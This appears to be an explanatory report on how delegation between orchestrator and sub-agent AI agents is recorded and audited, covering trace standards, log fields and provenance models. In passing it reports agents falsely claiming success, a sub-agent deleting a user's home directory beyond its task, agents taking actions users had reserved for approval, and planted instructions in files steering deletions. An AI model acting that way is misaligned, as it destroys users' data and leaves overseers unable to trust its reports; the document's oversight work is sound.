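# Auditability of Delegation Records in Hierarchical Multi-Agent AI Systems

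## Orchestrators, sub-agents and the records they leave

In a hierarchical multi-agent AI system, one AI agent divides a job and passes the parts to other agents, which may divide their parts again. A delegation record is the stored evidence of these hand-offs. It can include which agent sent the work, which one received it, when, the wording of the request, the permissions granted, and what came back. People need the record to establish who caused what after something has gone wrong, and they can also use it while the agents are working to decide whether to stop them. People disagree about how much it has to contain and who should be able to read it, partly because some companies have reasons to keep hand-offs hidden.

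### Agents and harnesses

A language model takes in a context (text, and sometimes images or video) and produces an output. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so engineers surround it with software that carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to it. This software is called the harness. An agent is "a model plus a harness", as defined in *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding tools. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is a harness for the model Claude.

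The harness runs a loop. It sends the model a prompt, and the model returns a request for an action, such as running the tests. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model finishes or the harness reaches a limit. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when it must stop.

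*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that writers still disagree about where a harness begins and ends. Macedo (2026) gives the strictest definition in *What makes a harness a harness*, which sets four conditions. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself; manage what enters and leaves the context; and have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. Without such a control, Macedo argues, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it claims to have done.

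Models sometimes generate reports of successes that never happened. When the harness runs a command and logs it, the log entry does not depend on the model's account of the command, so it is better evidence than any later report the agent generates about itself.

### Why agents divide work

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task from another agent and not directly from a person. Developers often call them parent and child. One agent can be both at once, if it receives a task and then splits it further. (Barbaste and colleagues keep the word "orchestrator" for something else, software that coordinates several complete harnesses from above.)

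OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers who build on its models, gives the two main reasons to split a job. Independent tasks can run in parallel, which saves time, and each sub-agent keeps its own context, so material from one task does not clutter another. The second reason matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a long job fills that space with old test results and file listings, which make the model's work worse.

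Splitting work among agents usually means paying for more model output. OpenAI advises staying with one agent when each step depends on the one before, when the job is small, or when several agents would be changing the same thing at once.

Hierarchical delegation is now a normal way to build a coding agent. Nine of the eleven coding tools that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 support multi-agent work. The researchers consider the spread of the same parent-and-workers pattern across these tools strong evidence of convergent evolution, but that may be an overstatement, because some of the similarity comes from copying. Their study describes the delegation tool in OpenHands, an open-source system, as conspicuously similar to Claude Code's, and it quotes a comment in another system, Hermes, that credits a competitor for part of its orchestrator prompt.

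### The life of one hand-off

A hand-off is a single act of delegation in which one agent sends another a task, message or follow-up, along with any accompanying context and permissions. OpenAI's system is a convenient example because each agent's name shows its ancestry. The top agent is `/root`, a reviewer it starts is `/root/reviewer`, and a tester started by that reviewer is `/root/reviewer/tester`. In the guide's main example, a developer asks `/root` to review a proposed code change with three sub-agents, which look for errors, security problems and missing tests respectively, and then to merge their findings. OpenAI kept this example in a later edition of the guide, where it runs on GPT-6.2 Sol.

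The hand-off begins when the orchestrator's model writes the sub-agent's task, known as the instruction text. The model writes this text during the run, based on its interpretation of the person's request, and usually no person sees it before the sub-agent starts work. In OpenAI's system, the model hands off the task through an action called `spawn_agent`. It can later use `send_message` to queue a message for an existing agent, or `followup_task` to give that agent more work. A sub-agent that makes a mistake late in a run may therefore have received several instructions, and the first may have been sound.

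The orchestrator also chooses how much of its own context to pass on. Barbaste and colleagues found that in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the `fork_turns` setting lets a sub-agent start with the parent's whole conversation, only the most recent turns, or none of it. Even when Codex copies the whole conversation, it first removes the parent's intermediate tool calls and reasoning. Mistral's tool, Vibe, always starts a sub-agent with a separate message history. An agent that starts this way has little information besides the instruction text, so it lacks any information the orchestrator had but left out.

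Systems differ considerably in the permissions they give sub-agents. Every agent in an OpenAI tree has the same tools. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a Codex sub-agent inherits the session's sandbox policy, which limits what its commands can access, unless the user has set a different policy for that type of agent. Hermes is stricter. It never gives a child a tool that its parent lacks, and it withholds six other tools, including, by default, the one for delegating again.

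The sub-agent then works in its own loop, reading files, running commands and perhaps delegating further. OpenAI's API sets no fixed limit on the number of levels of delegation. Codex allows one level by default, and OpenAI warns that raising the limit can cause a broad instruction to trigger repeated rounds of new sub-agents. Each level adds a link to the delegation chain, the sequence of hand-offs that connects an action to the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent took it.

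Finally, the sub-agent returns a result, and usually little else. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which the parent runs a script that starts many sub-agents at once and receives only their combined output, without their reasoning, tool calls or changes to files. An orchestrator that receives only this output cannot reliably report what its sub-agents did.

The evidence therefore has to come from logs. OpenAI's interface returns one entry for each delegation action and another for its outcome, linked by a shared identifier, and its message entries name the author and the recipient. Hand-off metadata is information of this kind, about a hand-off but separate from its text. A trace is a set of timed entries linked to show which step started which. The text of a hand-off can be harder to get. OpenAI has encrypted the instructions that pass between agents in Codex since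 early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*.

### The login module

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rework the login module of a company's website and update the tests to match. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents: one for the login code, one for the unit tests (which check single functions), and one for the integration tests (which check that the parts work together). After the job finishes, the developer finds that the third sub-agent has deleted test files the company still needed.

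When a sub-agent deletes something it should have kept, the orchestrator may have told it to, or the sub-agent may have misread a sound instruction. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) raises the same question about any file that a sub-agent should have left alone. The login story is similar to one in Daniel Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), where a sub-agent breaks a test suite and the developer cannot find out whether it was told to update the tests or, far too broadly, to rewrite them.

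Without the instruction text, the developer still has a log that shows when the third sub-agent started, every command it ran, including the one that removed the files, and its closing message. All of this fits both explanations. If the instruction was "replace the old integration tests", the sub-agent did roughly what the orchestrator asked, and the fault lies with the orchestrator or even with the developer's own request. If it was "update the integration tests for the new login code", the sub-agent went beyond its task.

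In less clear cases, the instruction may be ambiguous. Two competent engineers could read "Clean up the integration tests" differently. Or the wording may have been fine, but the orchestrator left out something it had learned earlier, such as that another team relied on those files. To detect that omission, the developer would need to know both the task and the context passed along with it.

The repair depends on whether the orchestrator or the sub-agent was at fault. If the orchestrator writes careless tasks, replacing the sub-agent's model won't help, because the orchestrator will write careless tasks for any sub-agent. A sub-agent that deletes files despite a sound instruction needs narrower permissions or a better model. Asking the agents what happened is a poor substitute for reading the recorded text because, as Macedo points out, a model under pressure tends to give whatever answer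 seems to satisfy the question.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of the other two, and means that someone checking a system can determine whether it followed the rules set for it and, if it didn't, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against the policy and assign responsibility.

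In the login case, the developer audits the system by spending an afternoon reading logs. Whether this produces useful findings depends on the system's auditability, which its builders determined long before, when they chose what the harness would store. The company achieves accountability if the developer can show with evidence that the deletion broke a company rule and that a particular agent's decision led to it.

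Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is almost true by definition, because they define accountability as something an auditor works out from evidence. In the everyday sense, a company can be answerable without any record. A customer who loses data can demand compensation from the company whether or not anyone knows which agent was at fault. But without a record, the company cannot find the faulty part or show that the fault lay with a supplier.

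They also distinguish auditability from observability, the tracing and dashboards that many engineering teams already have. A dashboard can show an operator that something happened without showing whether it was allowed or who was responsible. In their example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's request to the service but no record that A started the task, so a reader can see who acted last but can't trace the chain behind that action. In the login case, a log that stopped at the third sub-agent's delete command would have the same gap.

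### Who reads the record, and when

The most frequent reader of the records is the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agents for its own purposes and answers for what they do. In the login case this is the developer's company, which wants to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The provider, which supplies the model or agent service, wants to know whether its product misbehaved and whether the same thing could happen to other customers. A regulator asks whether the operator and provider kept to the rules. An outside auditor checks the evidence for someone who does not want to rely on the operator's word. The injured party, perhaps a customer locked out of an account by a fault that the missing tests would have caught, has the most at stake of the five but usually the least access to the records.

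Nian and colleagues point out that when several companies' systems take part in a job, each company may hold only part of the trace. For example, the operator might have the list of deleted files while the provider has the only readable copy of the instruction. They also note that details of who did what are lost when people copy an agent's output into a report or an email.

These readers also need the records at different times. Someone explaining a failure afterwards may have days to do it, but can use only what the system captured during the run. Someone intervening during the run needs the same facts within seconds. Codex offers some ways to intervene. When a sub-agent's action needs approval, the user sees a request labelled with the thread it came from, and can open that thread before answering. If the run has no way to ask a person, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent.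 The user can also redirect or stop a running sub-agent.

If the third sub-agent's delete command had triggered such a request, the developer could have saved the files. But the developer would have had to judge whether deleting them was part of the task, and the obvious thing to check is the instruction text. The instruction could also be checked earlier, before the sub-agent runs any command. Normally, only the operator and the provider can act that fast. Regulators, auditors and injured parties get involved later and depend on the records those two kept.

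## What a delegation record has to contain

Whoever chooses the fields of a log also decides, often without meaning to, which questions a reviewer can answer later. Nian and colleagues prove a small result about this for rules that software can check, such as "a sub-agent may delete files only after a person has approved it". Checking a log against such a rule shows that the rule was kept, that it was broken, or that the answer is undecidable. If the log format has no field for approvals, the answer is undecidable for every deletion, and recording more events does not help. This is close to common sense, but it suggests choosing the questions first and then the fields needed to answer them.

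Most of the questions a delegation record should answer come from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building legal and company rules into the software that runs agents. A reviewer should be able to tell who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, what tool that agent used, under whose authority it acted and which rules the action was checked against. For a failure like the deleted login tests, the reviewer also needs to know what instruction and context the sub-agent received and what it returned.

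### Who asked, who planned and who acted

The record should name the person or organisation behind the job, so that a reviewer can tell on whose behalf the agents acted. It should also keep the wording of the original request. Otherwise, a reviewer can compare a sub-agent's action only with the instruction from the agent above it, which may already differ from what the requester wanted.

This drift can be large. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while having access to the tool that faxes it. With no attacker involved, systems with one level of supervising agents took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, and systems with three levels did so in 19.8%. The deeper systems also had more agents and more hand-offs, so depth may not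 be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues count an action as authorised only if its authority leads back through the hand-offs to the user's request, so a reviewer needs the request to check whether an action was authorised.

A delegation record needs separate fields for the planner, which is the agent that chose the action, and the executor, which is the agent that issued the command. In the login case, a log with a single "agent" field would list the third sub-agent and omit the orchestrator. Each field also has to identify an individual running agent, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, because two sub-agents with the same model and settings otherwise look like one. The three sub-agents in the login job could easily have the same model and settings.

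### Authority and limits

A record of permissions should separate what the sender requested from what the system granted. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a revenue department's agent hands work to another agent and requests that it receive a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000. The system grants neither, because the department's agent has no payment right to pass on. From the requests alone, an auditor might conclude that the second agent could make payments. The grants would show that it couldn't, but not that the first agent had tried to pass on a right it never had.

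Permissions also change over time. Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can show that an agent used its authority without showing whether that authority was still valid. If the developer cancelled the login job at 10:08 and the deletion followed at 10:09, the reviewer needs both times. The record must therefore include the start, scope, expiry and any withdrawal of each permission.

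A valid permission may still be broader than the task requires. *MasDrift* describes an incident of July 2026 in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists the general mistake of treating technical access as delegated authority. A reviewer who can see the permissions but not the request is likely to make the same mistake.

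The last items in this group are the rules the system checked and the outcome of each check, including blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

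Some rules depend on categories that a log doesn't contain. For example, an auditor can't check a rule against deleting files that other teams use if the log lists file names and nothing marks which files are shared. Janssen argues that a record needs both the category and the relationship between events before it can support a legal finding. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record, but has reported no results. The claim therefore rests on constructed examples, which are convincing within their limits because an auditor can't determine a category from a log that omits it.

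### Instruction, context and result

As the login case showed, a reviewer without the instruction text can't tell a bad order from bad execution. Even the text may not be enough, because hand-offs tend to lose restrictions and keep facts. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) measured this on a scale where 1 means that every restriction survives word for word. Ordinary free-text hand-offs scored about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, while the facts that the next agent needed survived almost completely. Neither the receiving agent nor a reviewer can tell from the hand-off alone that a restriction applied to a fact, so the reviewer needs the sender's source material to notice the loss.

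A restriction can also stay in the text but lose its force. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone sends it out. The hand-off describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent asks for the document to be sent. In cases where the first agent had correctly found the obstacle, 97.2% of hand-offs had weakened or lost it after several rounds of compression. The test conditions encouraged this, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

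The same experiments show why a record of the outcome can't replace the text of the hand-off. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a set of damaged hand-offs led the next agent to a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Adding a prompt to check authorisation cut this to 1.6%, though 95.3% of the hand-offs were still defective. Anyone judging only by outcomes would have passed the defective hand-offs, which would have failed again wherever the extra prompt was missing.

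The record should also show where each piece of context came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the path that authority takes, from a person down to a tool, and the path that information takes. These paths can differ. If someone had planted the words "delete these tests" in a file that the third sub-agent read, the chain of authority would look normal, and only the source of the text would explain the deletion.

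The record needn't copy everything the agent could have consulted, which limits how much has to be stored. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the material that entered the model's context. The hand-off record in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) goes further and consists mostly of references to stored objects that nobody can alter, such as the task, context, obligations and evidence. It also has a field for unresolved items, where the missing security approval should have been recorded.

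### Why ordinary logs cannot identify the delegation

Ordinary logs lack many of these fields. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove that a reviewer cannot, in general, work out one of them, the delegation behind an action, from the rest of the log. They use "delegation" to mean a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. It can cover many actions, and an agent can pass it on to sub-agents.

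A log might list each event's actor, action, target, outcome and time, and perhaps trace links between events, but nothing that identifies the delegation each event belongs to. If there are two delegations, the events could be assigned to them in two different ways and the log would be the same, because none of its contents depend on the assignment. No method can therefore determine the correct assignment from the log alone.

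The number of possible answers grows quickly. If k delegations were active and the log contains n events, each event could belong to any of the k, which gives up to kⁿ assignments. Suppose the developer has two jobs running under one account: job A reworks the login module and job B tidies up old tests. The log shows an edit to the login code, an edit to a test and the deletion of the test files. Two delegations and three events allow 2³ = 8 assignments:

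AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB.

The third letter shows which job led to the deletion, and it is A in four of the eight assignments and B in the other four. Permissions can rule out some assignments. If job B had no access to the login code, the first letter must be A, which leaves four assignments, but they are still split evenly on the deletion. If job B had no right to delete, four assignments also remain, and all of them put the deletion under job A. With 20 events instead of three, there are 1,048,576 possible assignments before permissions rule any out.

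Mishra and Sharad's shortest example divides six events in two ways, by trace and by tool, but the two divisions are identical as printed. The error doesn't affect the proof, and a later example works. In that example, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft and writes a report, and each of these five events has its own trace. The events look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace.

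The proof depends entirely on the assumption that the log carries no information about delegation. Some systems do carry this information, for example in OpenAI's path-like agent names. The result matters most for logs that lack such names, such as the log of an outside database that records only which account connected to it.

### Attaching the delegation when the agent acts

Mishra and Sharad attach the delegation when the agent acts, because nobody can recover it later. They put a gateway, software that every tool call has to pass through, between the agents and their tools. The gateway attaches a delegation identifier tied to an authenticated person or service. If the agent received its authority from another agent, the gateway can link the new delegation to its parent. It then translates the tool's name for the operation into a common vocabulary and writes the event to the log. When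 it can't find a delegation, it marks the event "unbound" or "unknown" so that a missing record isn't mistaken for an action that nobody delegated.

The common vocabulary and fields are together called a common information model. Each event must have a time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, a human principal, an agent, a tool and a type of action. These fields let a reviewer look up everything that happened under one delegation across all the tools.

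The record needs a delegation identifier rather than a simpler session number, because one delegation can produce several sessions when agents retry or work in separate systems, and a flat number doesn't show which delegation came from which. The seven required fields are too few for hierarchical systems, since the schema makes both the parent delegation and the identifier of the individual running agent optional. If all three login sub-agents shared the developer's delegation identifier and the log omitted the optional fields, a reviewer could connect the deletion to the developer's job but not to a particular hand-off. Each hand-off should therefore get its own child delegation. The vocabulary should also have a separate term for deletion, since its minimum version has only "read", "write", "share" and "invoke".

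Mishra and Sharad tested the idea on simulated workloads with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events when a job ran parallel tasks in several tools, and 4% when it involved many retries. It recovered all of them in the multi-agent job, because each delegation happened to leave one connected trace. For that job, one of the ordinary methods left a median of 10,856 possible groupings (the method was grouping by trace according to the paper's text, but grouping by time according to its results table). A method that combined traces, time, users and tools recovered a median of 100% of the events, but this measure doesn't account for events wrongly included from other jobs.

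The gateway's score was guaranteed to be perfect because the correct answers came from the gateway. The tests are evidence of how badly guesswork can fail in conditions chosen to make it fail, but they are weak evidence of how well a gateway would work in a company. The storage and latency figures come from a small live system with about 70,000 events. The average event grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at full scale.

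The system deliberately does not record prompts, message contents or the model's reasoning. In one example, a user asks for a summary of the quarter's sales, and the agent reads a table of employees' pay and shares details in a large chat channel. The log links these actions to the user's delegation and shows that the agent's reach expanded, but not whether the agent misunderstood, followed an instruction planted in a document or did what another agent told it to do. The log also omits actions that bypass the gateway, although a reviewer with a list of the expected tools may notice that some are missing.

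### Why an orchestrator's summary is not enough

Besanson argues that using the short result a sub-agent returns as the record of its work discards the most important evidence. In *SARC*, every trace entry contains six items: the chain of people and agents behind the action, the planner, the executor, the tool, the authority in force, and the rules checked with their outcomes. The orchestrator's trace has to include these items for every sub-agent action. If it contains only "the agent decided X", a reader can't distinguish a decision that the orchestrator delegated from one that the sub-agent made alone.

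The software builds the record as the work proceeds. Before each hand-off, it creates a new entry under the delegating agent's entry. When the sub-agent finishes, the software attaches the sub-agent's full trace to the new entry. Sub-agents can delegate too, so the record is a tree. Flattening it into a list would keep every action but lose which hand-off led to each one.

A delegation record should show how an agent's authority was calculated, because a summary would hide the calculation. An agent may do only what its own permissions and those of everyone above it in the chain all allow. If the developer and the orchestrator may read, edit and delete files, but the sub-agent's role allows only reading and editing, the sub-agent may only read and edit. Deleting a file would break the rules even if the sub-agent's password for the file system allowed it.

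The harness can give the orchestrator's model a short result, which keeps its context small, and save the full data in a log that the model never reads. Besanson's experiments simulate a purchasing task and compare ways of enforcing rules. An automatic checker found no gaps in the *SARC* traces, but nobody measured whether reviewers assign blame more accurately with them. The case for keeping the full data still holds, because the model that writes the summary may itself be at fault. The six items don't include the instruction text, and *SARC* records the sub-task at each hand-off but doesn't require its exact words.

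### A complete record for the login module

The table gives invented details for the hand-off to the third sub-agent. In this version, the orchestrator had earlier opened a note in the test folder saying that the payments team uses the session tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The developer, for the company that runs the website |
| Original request | "Rework the login module and update the tests to match." |
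| Hand-off | Number 3, under the developer's request |
| Planner and sender | `/root`, running agent a1 |
| Executor and recipient | `/root/integration_tests`, running agent c7 |
| Start and end | 10:04:10 to 10:11:52 |
| Permissions requested | Read, edit and delete in the whole repository |
| Permissions granted | Read, edit and delete in `tests/`, until the job ends; not withdrawn |
| Instruction text | "Clean up the integration tests so that they match the new login code." |
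| Context passed on | The new login code and a list of failing tests |
| Sender's context at the time | Stored copy, including the note about the payments team, opened at 10:02 |
| Rules checked | Delete only inside `tests/`: passed. Keep files marked as shared: undecidable, because no file had a mark |
| Actions | 10:09:31, deleted six files in `tests/integration/session/` using the command line |
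| Result returned | "Integration tests updated. All tests pass." |
| Unresolved items | None listed |

With all of this information, the developer can explain the loss. The instruction was vague, the sub-agent stayed within its permissions, and the orchestrator had the one fact that would have prevented the deletion but didn't pass it on. Most of the fault lies with the orchestrator, and some with the company, whose rule about shared files depended on missing information.

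### Three levels of record

Few systems would keep the whole table. A provider or operator could keep only the hand-off metadata, or the metadata with a fingerprint of the text (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text changes), or the metadata with the full text and context. In the login case they would settle the following:

| Question | Metadata only | Metadata and fingerprint | Full text and context |
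|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent deleted the files, and who started it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did its permissions cover the deletion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the instruction change on its way to the sub-agent? | No | Yes, with a fingerprint from each end | Yes, with a copy from each end |
| Did the orchestrator ask for the deletion? | No | Only if someone produces the text | It used vague wording that allowed it |
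| Did it leave out the payments team's note? | No | Only if someone produces both contexts | Yes, it did |
| Why did it leave the note out? | No | No | No |

Metadata is enough to find the right sub-agent and rule out a breach of permissions, which may be all that anyone wants for many small failures. But it isn't enough to divide the blame between the orchestrator and the sub-agent.

The fingerprint helps when someone else has the text. If the provider later produces an instruction and claims the orchestrator sent it, the developer can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. If the provider refuses to produce the text or has deleted it, the developer knows little more than they would from metadata alone.

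A matching fingerprint also doesn't mean that the instruction was right. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator list a user's requirements and ordinary software sign the list, which protects it as a fingerprint does. When an attacker altered the list on its way to the other agents, 79.2% of runs with the main model broke a requirement if the list was unsigned, and none did if it was signed. But when the attacker added a single line before the signing, the share of runs that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with that model, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. In all of those failures with signed lists, the list was already wrong when the software signed it, so a reviewer with only the signature would not have found the error.

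Full text and context would expose an error of that kind to anyone who compared the list with the user's request. In the login case, they show that the orchestrator had the note and the sub-agent didn't. The record must include the sender's context as well as what the sender passed on, because a reviewer who sees only what was passed on has no reason to suspect that a note existed. Even a record with both doesn't show why the orchestrator left the note out. The model may have treated it as irrelevant or lost track of it among the other files.

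## Standards for capturing hand-offs

When each company holds only part of the evidence, a reviewer has to join their logs. To match entries across logs, the reviewer needs a shared identifier and needs to know that the logs use terms like "agent" and "parent" in the same way. Engineers solved most of the identifier problem before AI agents were common, but they haven't agreed on how to define the terms. The most detailed proposals for recording hand-offs are still drafts by individuals.

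### How a trace follows a job

Distributed tracing is a method for following one job through many programs. Each program records each piece of work it does as a span, which has a name, start and end times, and its own identifier. If one piece of work starts another, the child span also contains the parent span's identifier. All the spans in a job share a trace identifier, so a reader can collect them from different logs and rebuild the tree of parent and child spans.

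This only works if the identifiers travel with the work. The usual method is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It defines a short line called `traceparent`, which a program adds to each web request it sends:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The line starts with the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the sender's current span. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded its own part of the trace.

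Suppose that the login agents run as separate web services, and that the third sub-agent deletes files by sending a request to a file service. The trace then grows as follows:

1. The developer's request arrives without a `traceparent`. The orchestrator's harness creates a trace identifier and opens a span.
2. The orchestrator hands the integration tests to the sub-agent. Its harness sends the request with a `traceparent` that contains the trace identifier and the identifier of the orchestrator's span.
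3. The sub-agent's harness reads that line, opens a span of its own and records the orchestrator's span as the parent.
4. The sub-agent calls the file service. Its harness keeps the trace identifier but replaces the span identifier with its own.
5. The file service opens a span for the deletion and records the sub-agent's span as the parent.

With shortened identifiers, the three logs together contain this:

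| Span | Parent | Work |
|---|---|---|
| `b7ad` | none | Orchestrator handles the login job |
| `00f0` | `b7ad` | Third sub-agent updates the integration tests |
| `b9c7` | `00f0` | File service deletes six files |

A reviewer who starts from the deletion can follow the parents back to the orchestrator, even if three companies wrote the three entries.

The parent link shows which call started which, but not whether the caller had the right to make the call or on whose behalf it was made. W3C forbids companies to put personal or sensitive information in the header because the header may pass through third parties' systems, so it can't name the developer. A companion header, `tracestate`, lets each tracing company add its own entry, but a company has to overwrite its entry when the job returns to its system. If a job goes from company A to company B and back, the header no longer contains A's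 original entry.

Some hand-offs also don't fit well into a tree of calls. A span has only one parent, but a sub-agent may receive a task and then two follow-ups, and an orchestrator may merge the results of three sub-agents. Tracing software usually allows extra links between spans for such cases, but the harness's developers must remember to create them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

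Trace Context carries the identifiers but doesn't specify what else goes into a span. For the other contents, many programs use the names defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies software and a common vocabulary for traces, logs and measurements. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the vocabulary for AI agents. A hand-off appears as an `invoke_agent` span, which can contain `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool use.

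An `invoke_agent` span must record the operation and the provider. It must also include the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, when these are available. The conventions have no standard field for the permissions granted or the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The sending agent can be identified only through the parent span. The agent identifier may also be less specific than a reviewer needs. The example in the conventions identifies a configured assistant, so every running copy of that assistant would share the same identifier, and the reviewer would have to tell the copies apart by their spans.

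The instruction text is also missing by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that tracing software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often sensitive and large. A developer who wants the text can store it in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments, or store it separately and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, since the operator can then give engineers access to the timings but not the messages.

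By default, standard AI traces leave out tool arguments as well as prompts, according to OpenTelemetry's 2026 post *Inside the LLM Call*. If the third sub-agent deleted the files from the command line, a default trace would show that it used a command-line tool at 10:09:31 but not which command it ran. This is less than the metadata-only record described earlier, which identified the agent that deleted the files.

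With capture switched on, the instruction text should appear in both the output of the orchestrator's model and the input of the sub-agent's model, so a reviewer can compare the two copies. But the recorded text may differ from what the agents exchanged, because OpenTelemetry allows tracing software to shorten messages and lets an operator's own code change them before storage, for example to remove passwords. An auditor would need to know which changes the operator's code makes.

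OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", which means they can change, and they have already changed a good deal. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the separate log event for each message with three combined fields and renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools to keep the old format as the default until users ask for the new one. Two tools can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same fact, and a search for the new name would miss every entry recorded under the old one.

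In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to their own repository, which at first had no releases. The conventions were still in development in August, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models. TrueFoundry advises companies to adopt them but keep track of the version.

Support also differs among coding agents. In its 2026 post, OpenTelemetry lists GitHub Copilot in VS Code as exporting full traces. Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports both, plus traces in beta. An auditor can sometimes rebuild the tree of hand-offs from log events, but only if the events contain the right identifiers.

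### Acting on behalf of someone

Traces have no good way to express responsibility, but an older W3C standard, *PROV-DM* (2013), does. It is a general model for describing how something came about. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a text. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents in this sense, so the developer, the company, the orchestrator and the sub-agent would all count.

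The model connects these with named relations. A description of the login case could contain the following:

- The orchestrator's planning *used* the developer's request and the payments team's note.
- The instruction text *was generated by* that planning.
- The deletion *was associated with* the third sub-agent.
- The sub-agent *acted on behalf of* the orchestrator, which *acted on behalf of* the developer.

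W3C calls the last relation delegation. One agent receives authority and responsibility for a specific activity, and the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student publishes a web page about a university department at the department's request, and both are responsible for the page. This suits hierarchical systems well because the orchestrator stays in the record after passing on the work. However, the relation is very broad, covering both contracts and cases where an agent chooses on its own to take on a task for someone else. A statement that the sub-agent acted on behalf of the developer therefore does not prove that the developer had allowed the action.

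PROV can also record the instruction text as a "plan", an entity that describes the steps an agent intends to take, and a reviewer can compare the plan with what happened. It can describe the orchestrator's omission too, because W3C distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. For example, an artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The record could similarly show that the orchestrator's planning used the payments team's note but that the instruction text didn't derive from it. Someone still has to judge whether one thing derives from another, because W3C doesn't specify how to decide.

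Renan Souza and colleagues extended the PROV model to AI agents in *PROV-AGENT* (2025). They treat an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, calls to models and tools as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A reviewer can then trace an error from the response where it appeared to the later work that relied on it. They designed PROV-AGENT for scientific workflows, where the main worry is that one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. It is better suited to tracing how information spread than to checking what an agent had permission to do.

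### Two drafts for audit records

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2026 deal directly with records of delegation. The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but neither draft is one of them. Individuals submitted both. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone replaces it.

The broader one, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), was published in May and revised on 7 September. The current version expires on 11 March 2027. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

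Their architecture has three layers. In the base layer, each participant records its own behaviour, so nobody has to rely on one central observer. The user's software records requests and approvals, agents record actions and delegations, and outside services record the requests they receive. The service's record is especially useful because it describes the request as the service received it, not as the agent reported it.

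The next layer is a shared audit context that travels with each request. Kühlewind and Birkholz see W3C's trace headers as a possible basis for this but want to add identity, delegation and permissions. They suggest headers for the current actor, the party it acts for, the chain of agents so far and the state of its permissions. The top layer is optional and provides outside evidence that the records are genuine, such as entries in a log kept by an independent party.

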